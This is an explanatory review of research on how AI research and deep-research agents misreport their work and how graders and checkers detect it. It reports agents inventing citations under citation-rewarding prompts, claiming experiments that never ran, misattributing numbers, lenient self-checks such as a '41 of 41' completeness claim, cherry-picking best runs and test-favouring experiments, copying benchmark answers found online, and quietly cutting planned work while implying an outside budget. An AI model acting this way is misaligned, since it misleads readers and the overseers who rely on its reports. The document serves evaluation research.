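| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Gemini Deep Research had the highest score on *ResearchRubrics* when that benchmark came out. In this study, 92% of its conclusions on questions from the same benchmark had material smoothing. Gemini may have changed between the two tests, but the results suggest that a report can score well on a rubric and still overstate its conclusions.

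The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. That person agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material smoothing, so the table may overstate the problem. The gap between Gemini and the GPT models is probably too large for this alone to explain.

When users asked which of two methods was more promising, agents tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. In other cases, they extended a result from one setting to all settings, or assumed that several techniques would work together because each worked separately.

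Another possible cause, based on the agents' logs, is that they cited many documents without opening them. Luna opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna relied mostly on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which would often leave out a study's limitations. The figure for Sonnet 5 counts only explicit requests for a full page, so it doesn't show how much text the agent saw in its search results. Readers of the report can't tell which cited pages the agent opened, but a grader with access to the log can flag the unopened ones.

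Singha Roy and colleagues then had both agents write their reports again, with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or with both:

| Condition | Luna: material smoothing | Sonnet 5: material smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

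The combination worked much better than either change alone, which makes sense because an agent can't report a limitation it hasn't seen. In a separate test, the agents revised their reports using the evidence collected for the smoothing score. Luna's score on ResearcherBench's own rubric rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without that evidence. But the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may explain part of the gain.

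### Do models invent sources because it pays?

An agent that browses can copy URLs from its search results, but a model that answers from memory may make up its references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training encourages this. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, an invented citation gets the same reward as a real one.

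Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before testing any model. It used 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure but real ones, and a third had none. The main analysis covered 12 versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of the three model families included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and one version from each of three stages of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. None of the models could browse.

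The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. These are the estimated shares of answers with at least one invented citation:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The effect of the request differed by 47.8 points between the two groups, and still by 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models. Base models rarely cited anything, so their low figures don't show that they were careful. In one family, 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final model's. One of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, did cite often, and it also invented more when asked for sources.

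Longer answers have room for more citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. Post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of these answers, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the increase.

The evidence that rewards caused the problem is weaker. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a real reference exists but the model probably doesn't know it. The estimated rate on those questions rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it also rose sharply on the other questions. Most of the increase was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates sample answers and receives no rewards, which counts against the reward-hacking explanation.

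Naboulsi also built a simple preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. Between a base model's answer and a post-trained model's, it preferred the post-trained one 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and realistic detail hardly affected its choices. This shows how a careless grader could favour models that invent more sources. The speed-camera rubric that gave points for an invented evaluation has the same weakness. Naboulsi's result isn't evidence about the rewards that developers use, though.

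Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may simply be following instructions, supplying two citations when a user asks for two, whether or not the citations are real. Telling the explanations apart would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect.

The exact rates are also uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the automated system. On a deliberately difficult sample of 150, the system caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of the citations it called invented really were. Partway through the study, it also became more likely to call citations invented, though tests found little sign that this favoured either group. The large difference between base and post-trained models is more reliable than any single percentage.

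The results may not apply to research agents, which can search, or to the strongest commercial models, which the study did not include. Giving models permission to be unsure cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

### What human reviewers miss

Invented references can survive in documents from organisations with good reason to check them. *A major KPMG report on AI*… (Hale, 2026) describes one such case, in which a large consulting firm published a report containing many AI hallucinations. In the story, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and so has an interest in the issue, warns that hallucinated citations are increasing. Conference peer reviewers have also let invented references through.

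A good fake citation looks exactly like a real one, so a reviewer has no reason to look it up. At five minutes per source, checking every source in a report with 50 of them would take more than four hours.

Programs are better suited to this work, but a failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. In Naboulsi's study, database lookups agreed with the human labels for only 46% of the references in a sample of 50, partly because the databases don't contain every real work. Adding a language model that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, but a checker that accepted every reference would have scored 88%, because 88% of the sample was real.

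A checker also needs a rule for references that are partly wrong. Naboulsi counted a real paper cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title listed with another paper's authors as invented. Without such a rule, two studies could report very different fabrication rates for the same references.

Deciding whether a claim is true is harder still, even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave people with PhD-level expertise claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Unaided, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. They may have done better with more time or with help, but one unaided reading by an expert is not a reliable answer key for testing an automated checker.

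### What a program can settle

A program can confirm that a link works, that a claim has no citation, or that a quoted number appears on a page. With a language model, it can also check most plain factual claims against accessible sources. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted and found 95 correct. None of the five errors was an invention, but they could still matter to a patient. For example, one answer gave a treatment recommendation a stronger class than the guideline does.

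This setting was relatively easy because the guidelines are authoritative and the checker had their text. In the study, 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second language model disputed were wrong (3 of 11), compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen accepted claims (2 of 89). The sample was small, but sending disputed claims to a person is a sensible way to use limited time.

Paywalls need separate treatment. When Naboulsi's judge reviewed 6,852 citations that databases had marked as real, it could not settle 2.7% of them (3.6% in medicine). It reported blocked access in about a quarter of the unsettled cases. The judge was mainly checking whether each work existed. Checking whether a work supports a claim often requires the full text, so paywalls should be a bigger obstacle there. If a grader counts a blocked page as a failed citation, an agent can score better by citing a free blog post instead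 of the paywalled journal article it is based on. It would be fairer to report blocked sources separately and have someone with library access check a sample.

Court cases pose a different problem because a quick search can confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming that the volume and page number belong to it. Naboulsi's judge decided on almost half of the legal citations after one lookup and accepted 90% of those, so it may have missed some invented ones.

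A weak source can pass every check. If a blog post states that cameras cut deaths by half, a report that cites it for that claim has perfect precision. *DEER* measures source reliability and diversity, and *RubricAtlas* has a rule about whether a source is qualified to support the claim. Applying that rule can require outside knowledge. Somebody who knows the field can tell whether an unfamiliar report is a careful evaluation or a company's advertisement, but the judge in *RubricAtlas* has no web access to look this up.

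Selective citing is the hardest fault to detect automatically. The smoothing score only covers documents that the report cites, so an agent could improve its score by never citing studies that disagree. *DeepTRACE* found that deep-research agents were still highly one-sided on debate questions even when they cited thoroughly. *RubricAtlas* has a rule about how reports treat conflicting evidence, and its two judges ranked agents fairly similarly on it (tau 0.69). But they agreed poorly on individual questions (kappa at most 0.29), so the rule is little help in deciding whether a particular report is balanced. A checker could run its own search for contrary studies, but somebody would still have to decide which were good enough to include.

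## Can skipped or misreported work be seen in the final paper?

An agent can skip an experiment, or report a number from the wrong one, and still produce a paper that reads well. Some people believe a careful reader can catch this from the text, because false results tend to conflict with something else in the paper. Others argue that nobody can grade such a paper without its code and logs.

Some numbers in a paper limit what others can be. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average can be 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47. *Beyond fabrication* describes two tools from psychology that use this kind of reasoning. GRIM flags averages that are impossible for the sample size, and statcheck recomputes p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers its developers examined. These checks take little effort and work even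 if the author shares nothing beyond the paper. But they can't catch a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the paper. For example, an agent that ran nine simulations could write "ten" without contradicting anything else it reported.

In the most direct test, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), a language model looked for four faults in the work of automated research systems: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. This is good evidence that the logs and code contain information the paper lacks, but it doesn't show that a human specialist would do as badly with the paper alone. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that its automated reviewer "cannot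 be trusted in isolation", and that a review with access to the agents' files reveals three kinds of failure.

### Three gates

Lee and colleagues built *Into the Unknown* on the assumption that graders need the files. Ten scientists, nearly all with past or present ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to colour science. They said in advance what a successful paper must contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

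Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team restarted it up to five times to review and finish its work. The task description stated every condition in the rubrics, so no agent had to guess what the graders wanted.

Each submission faced three gates:

- **Integrity:** the reported work took place, the numbers trace to the logs, and the paper matches the code.
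- **Completeness:** the submission contains all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable. Under strict grading, a submission passes a gate only if it passes every item. A second version requires 90% of the items. These are the numbers of papers that passed each gate, with strict grading first:

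| Agent | Papers | Integrity (strict / 90%) | Completeness (strict / 90%) | Sufficiency (strict / 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| The other four | 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
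| Total | 135 | 21 / 31 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 12 |

No paper passed all three gates, and 114 failed on integrity.

Strict grading makes agents look more different than they are. According to *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the same verdicts, the integrity rubrics average about 18 items per paper. If items are independent and an agent passes each with probability 0.98, it passes all 18 about 70% of the time. At 0.90 this falls to 15%, and at 0.65 to nearly zero. But papers that failed the gate usually failed more than one item. The judge recorded 469 failed items, about four for each of these papers, and six of the nine agents had no paper that reached even 90%.

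The failures fall into overlapping categories:

| Integrity failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that nobody completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are wrong | 15 |
| The code contains a typed-in result presented as computed | 2 |

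Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which is too strong for some of them. For example, the judge faulted one paper for reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another for reporting ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. Both statements are false, but an agent could make either mistake by describing its plan rather than what it did.

The completeness gate partly checks paperwork. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, such as a timestamped plan or the training log for each seed. A paper can contain good science without these records, but a checker needs them to find out whether the agent did what it planned. Scientific failures were also common, with 83 papers missing targets that the scientist had set.

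### Forty-one out of forty-one

One run shows how an agent can miss its own omission. Claude Fable 5 had to compare several kernels, a type of mathematical function, and it went wrong in four steps:

1. Its plan included four families of kernels, each at two settings, 6 and 7.
2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments, but listed these families only at setting 7.
3. It wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of expected experiments from the launcher, not from the plan.
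4. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and that no output was missing.

Let *P* be the set of planned runs, *L* the launcher's list and *D* the runs that finished. The checker calculated

|*D* ∩ *L*| / |*L*| = 41/41,

when the agent needed to know |*D* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|. If everything else on the launcher's list was also in the plan, the answer was 41/45. In later reviews, the agent kept relying on the checker and never compared it with the plan.

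A reader of the paper would have no reason to doubt "41 of 41", but someone with the files could find the gap in minutes by comparing the plan with the launcher. This could happen without the agent deceiving anyone, so looking for signs of deception in its notes would not have helped.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce either of two named benchmarks from the original paper. It treated a match on a simpler synthetic example as sufficient and later declared that all integrity checks had passed. In 34 submissions, agents noticed they had missed a requirement but reported it as a limitation instead of fixing it. In 21, they reduced the work without permission.

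### How reliable the verdicts are

To test the grading, the team gave each scientist three anonymous papers by different agents on their own topic. The scientists answered three questions, and the team split their answers into separate criticisms. It then counted how many criticisms a rubric item covered, and how often the judge agreed on those:

| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
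|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the proposed follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it close to the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

On quality and impact, the judge agreed with 64% of the criticisms that the rubric covered, but with only 48% of all 73 criticisms. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge rated the paper well on both relevant rubric items because the paper compared many earlier methods.

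The perfect score on the first question is less impressive because the scientists who made the criticisms had also set the conditions in the rubrics, which made agreement likely. The test also measures only whether the judge finds the faults that scientists find, not how often it objects to something a scientist would accept. No paper was good enough to show whether the judge would recognise a success.

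More importantly, this test provides little evidence about the 114 integrity failures. The scientists received the papers without the logs, and nobody asked them whether the reported work had taken place. The count of 114 depends almost entirely on the LLM judge.

A judge's consistency is easier to measure. Two judges graded the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Yet Opus was more consistent on single integrity items (92.7% against Astra's 87.6%). Both results are possible because the gate is strict, so a changed verdict on one item changes the overall grade only when the paper passes every other item. More of Opus's changes fell on the items that decided the grade.

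GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, was also one of the agents under test, and it came first. *Beyond fabrication* therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions for integrity, using the same rubrics in different agent software. Opus passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, and Opus was the more lenient judge on seven of those. Both judges found the fewest faults in work by OpenAI's agents and the most in work by the open-weight agents, so GPT-6 Astra's high rank is probably not due only to favouritism towards itself. Opus was most lenient towards agents built on Anthropic's models, though the difference could be due to chance.

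The exact pass rate is uncertain because nobody settled which judge was right on the items where they disagreed, but even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A paper whose numbers don't match the records might contain invented results, or real results with the wrong labels. *Beyond fabrication* tries to separate the two. Its annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 divide as follows:

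| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support the number as described | 158 |
| The number exists only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| The number is not in the available files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files. After correcting for how the sample was drawn, the share is 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another reported the baseline run's fidelity of 0.9992 as the new method's result. The study concludes that agents typically misattribute real numbers rather than invent them.

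This conclusion goes somewhat further than the count supports. To test its methods, the study also changed the last digits of real numbers from the papers, which made them wrong. About 88% of these altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the agents' files, which contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match by coincidence. For example, one paper reported an overhead of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The fidelity of 0.9992 is much more convincing, because the file gives it for the same quantity in a closely related run. The study does not count how many of the 47 are of each kind, so the share of true misattributions could be well below four in five.

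The practical lesson holds either way. A program that simply searched the files for each reported number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones.

### Tracing a number to its run

The study's own checker looks at what surrounds a number as well as its value. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each entry. If *C* is the set of words from the paper and *E* the set from the file, the score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).
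3. It repeats this for ten decoys, which are false values made by changing the last digit or digits of the number.
4. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

Suppose the paper has four relevant words, the file entry has three, and they share two. Together they have five different words, so the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or 0.45. In one real case, the checker certified a paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 because a result file had a value of 0.87487 under almost the same name. In another, the checker did not certify the number 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

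The annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%). But in the test on new papers, it certified only 23% of the results, and an estimated 57% of the rest were traceable. A person therefore needs to check any uncertified number, since treating it as false would be wrong more often than not.

A language model that received the same evidence as the annotators accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Using the two together is a sensible way to decide what a person should read.

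The checker's results for whole agents need more caution. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case, because it passed about 90% of the judge's integrity items but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The study suggests that the judge examined a few headline numbers in each paper and that the rest were harder to trace.

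It attributes the gap between agents to the papers rather than the checker, because the checker found traceable numbers about equally often for Sol and for the others in the labelled sample. But that sample was chosen to include many certified numbers. Across all papers, the checker finds only about a third of the traceable numbers, yet to certify 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers with its usual accuracy, it must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones there. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from clearer labels in the files of OpenAI's agents. Clear labels are useful, but a poorly labelled number isn't necessarily wrong.

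### The best run and the convenient dataset

A paper can also mislead even when every number in it is real and correctly labelled. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye's test in which agents had to invent a training technique, agents repeated nearly the same training run many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed selection that went beyond the task.

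Suppose a new technique has no effect, and results vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the agent picks the best run separately for each dataset, every dataset will show a similar gain. A reader who sees only one result per dataset can't tell that there were ten runs, though all ten are recorded in the log.

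The selection can be part of the system's design. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that choose internally which experiments to write up. They reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Both systems systematically favoured experiments with good test scores. This defeats the purpose of a test set, which is to give one final measurement after all choices have been made. The resulting paper can overstate how well the chosen experiment works even if it describes that experiment accurately.

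Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems secretly trained on test data. They randomly flipped a known share of the labels, which limits the score that any honest method can be expected to reach. With 30% of the labels flipped, the limit is 70%. They found no such cheating. But in one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% because it had tested on only part of the data, and in another it made up its own dataset. It logged faster training or prototyping as the reason, but neither run's paper disclosed what it had done. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs, and its papers did not always disclose this.

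Some poor choices were careless rather than self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time when it saw only the names, but 47% of the time when it also saw the best previous scores. If a paper reports four easy benchmarks, readers can't tell that harder ones were skipped unless they know what the other 16 were.

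### Answers found by searching

A deep-research agent may also be able to skip work by finding the answer to a test question on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, credit Han and colleagues (2025) with the first formal account of this problem. Han and colleagues looked for visits to Hugging Face, which hosts many test datasets. But copies of test questions also appear on exam websites and forums, and a visit to a dataset's page does not prove that the agent saw the answer.

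Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels: a search returns addresses related to the benchmark, a page contains the question or its source passage, or a page contains both the question and its answer. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent with complete logs, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent came across the answers to 24% of the questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

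The effect on scores is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4% on 149 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult test across many subjects. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search returned a suspicious address (20.8%). But those 77 may have been harder. On two other benchmarks, the agent did better on the questions without suspicious addresses. Searches led to an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised the score by about two points at most.

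The logs give clearer evidence about individual questions. In one run, the agent found the answer on a homework-help site, abandoned its own reasoning and copied the site's answer. The final answer was correct, and nothing in it showed that it had been copied.

An open question has no answer to copy, but its rubric may come from a published article. *DeepResearch Bench II* penalizes citing that article, but an agent could avoid the penalty by reading it and citing the studies it draws on. Only the log would show that the agent had opened the article. Wang and colleagues tested short questions with fixed answers, so their rates can't be applied to these reports. Reading the article is also less obviously cheating than looking up a fixed answer, since a good researcher would want to read the best review of the subject, but it is a shortcut because the grader's criteria come from the same text.

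### Doing less, openly or quietly

Researchers often have good reasons to do less than they planned. An experiment may prove too slow, or early results may make it pointless. If they report this in the paper, readers can judge the evidence that remains, though they may still reject the paper. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents made no substantial progress on the research questions, the original authors rejected both papers.

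It can be hard to tell whether a reduction in planned work is honest. In one run that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent had to design a function that switches between two models of the forces between atoms, then show in simulations of radiation damage that this made the calculation more stable. The agent decided that it had "budget for only ~25-30 cascades total" (cascades are the simulations) and cut the plan. After seven of 24 simulations in one batch had finished, it chose to base the stability claim on an indirect argument instead of the measurement specified in the task, and revised the abstract "to make that claim honestly".

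The agent drafted a sentence for the paper saying that the highest energy tested "is where our budget stops". The log shows that the agent set this budget itself because the simulations were slow. A reader of the sentence would learn that the tests were limited, but would naturally assume that somebody else had imposed the limit.

Graders can easily make misreporting worse. Suppose a rubric gives five points for repeating an experiment with ten random seeds. One agent runs six and reports six, so it gets nothing. Another runs six and reports ten, and a judge that reads only the paper gives it all five points. Training agents on these scores will reinforce misreporting. Separate gates for integrity and sufficiency avoid this if the judge can read the logs. The first agent then passes on integrity and fails on sufficiency, while the second fails on both.

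### What the logs can settle

With complete logs, a checker can establish whether a run took place, how many other runs there were, which run the paper reports, which pages the agent opened, and whether it wrote the prediction before it saw the result. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Checking seems practical, since grading all 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each, while an agent needed 14 hours on average to produce one. However, the provenance checker could not process 33 of the 135, mostly because the files were too big or took too long to search.

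Disclosure also has to cover the calculations and experiments behind the results. The agent may have calculated some of the six numbers missing from the files while writing and never saved them. Even a log kept by the surrounding software would not include experiments run on a machine outside the recorded system.

Some disputes about integrity would remain even with complete records. The two judges read the same files, but one passed six of the 30 papers and the other passed 12. They had to decide whether a difference between the paper and the code was important enough to count, and a log can't settle that. Logs also don't reliably show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake.

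Finally, an experiment can be badly designed even if the reported number comes from exactly the run the paper names. Other faults depend on a reader's judgment. Lee and colleagues report that most of the quality and impact criticisms their rubrics missed or misjudged were subjective. For example, one scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story, which could not have been settled by searching the files.
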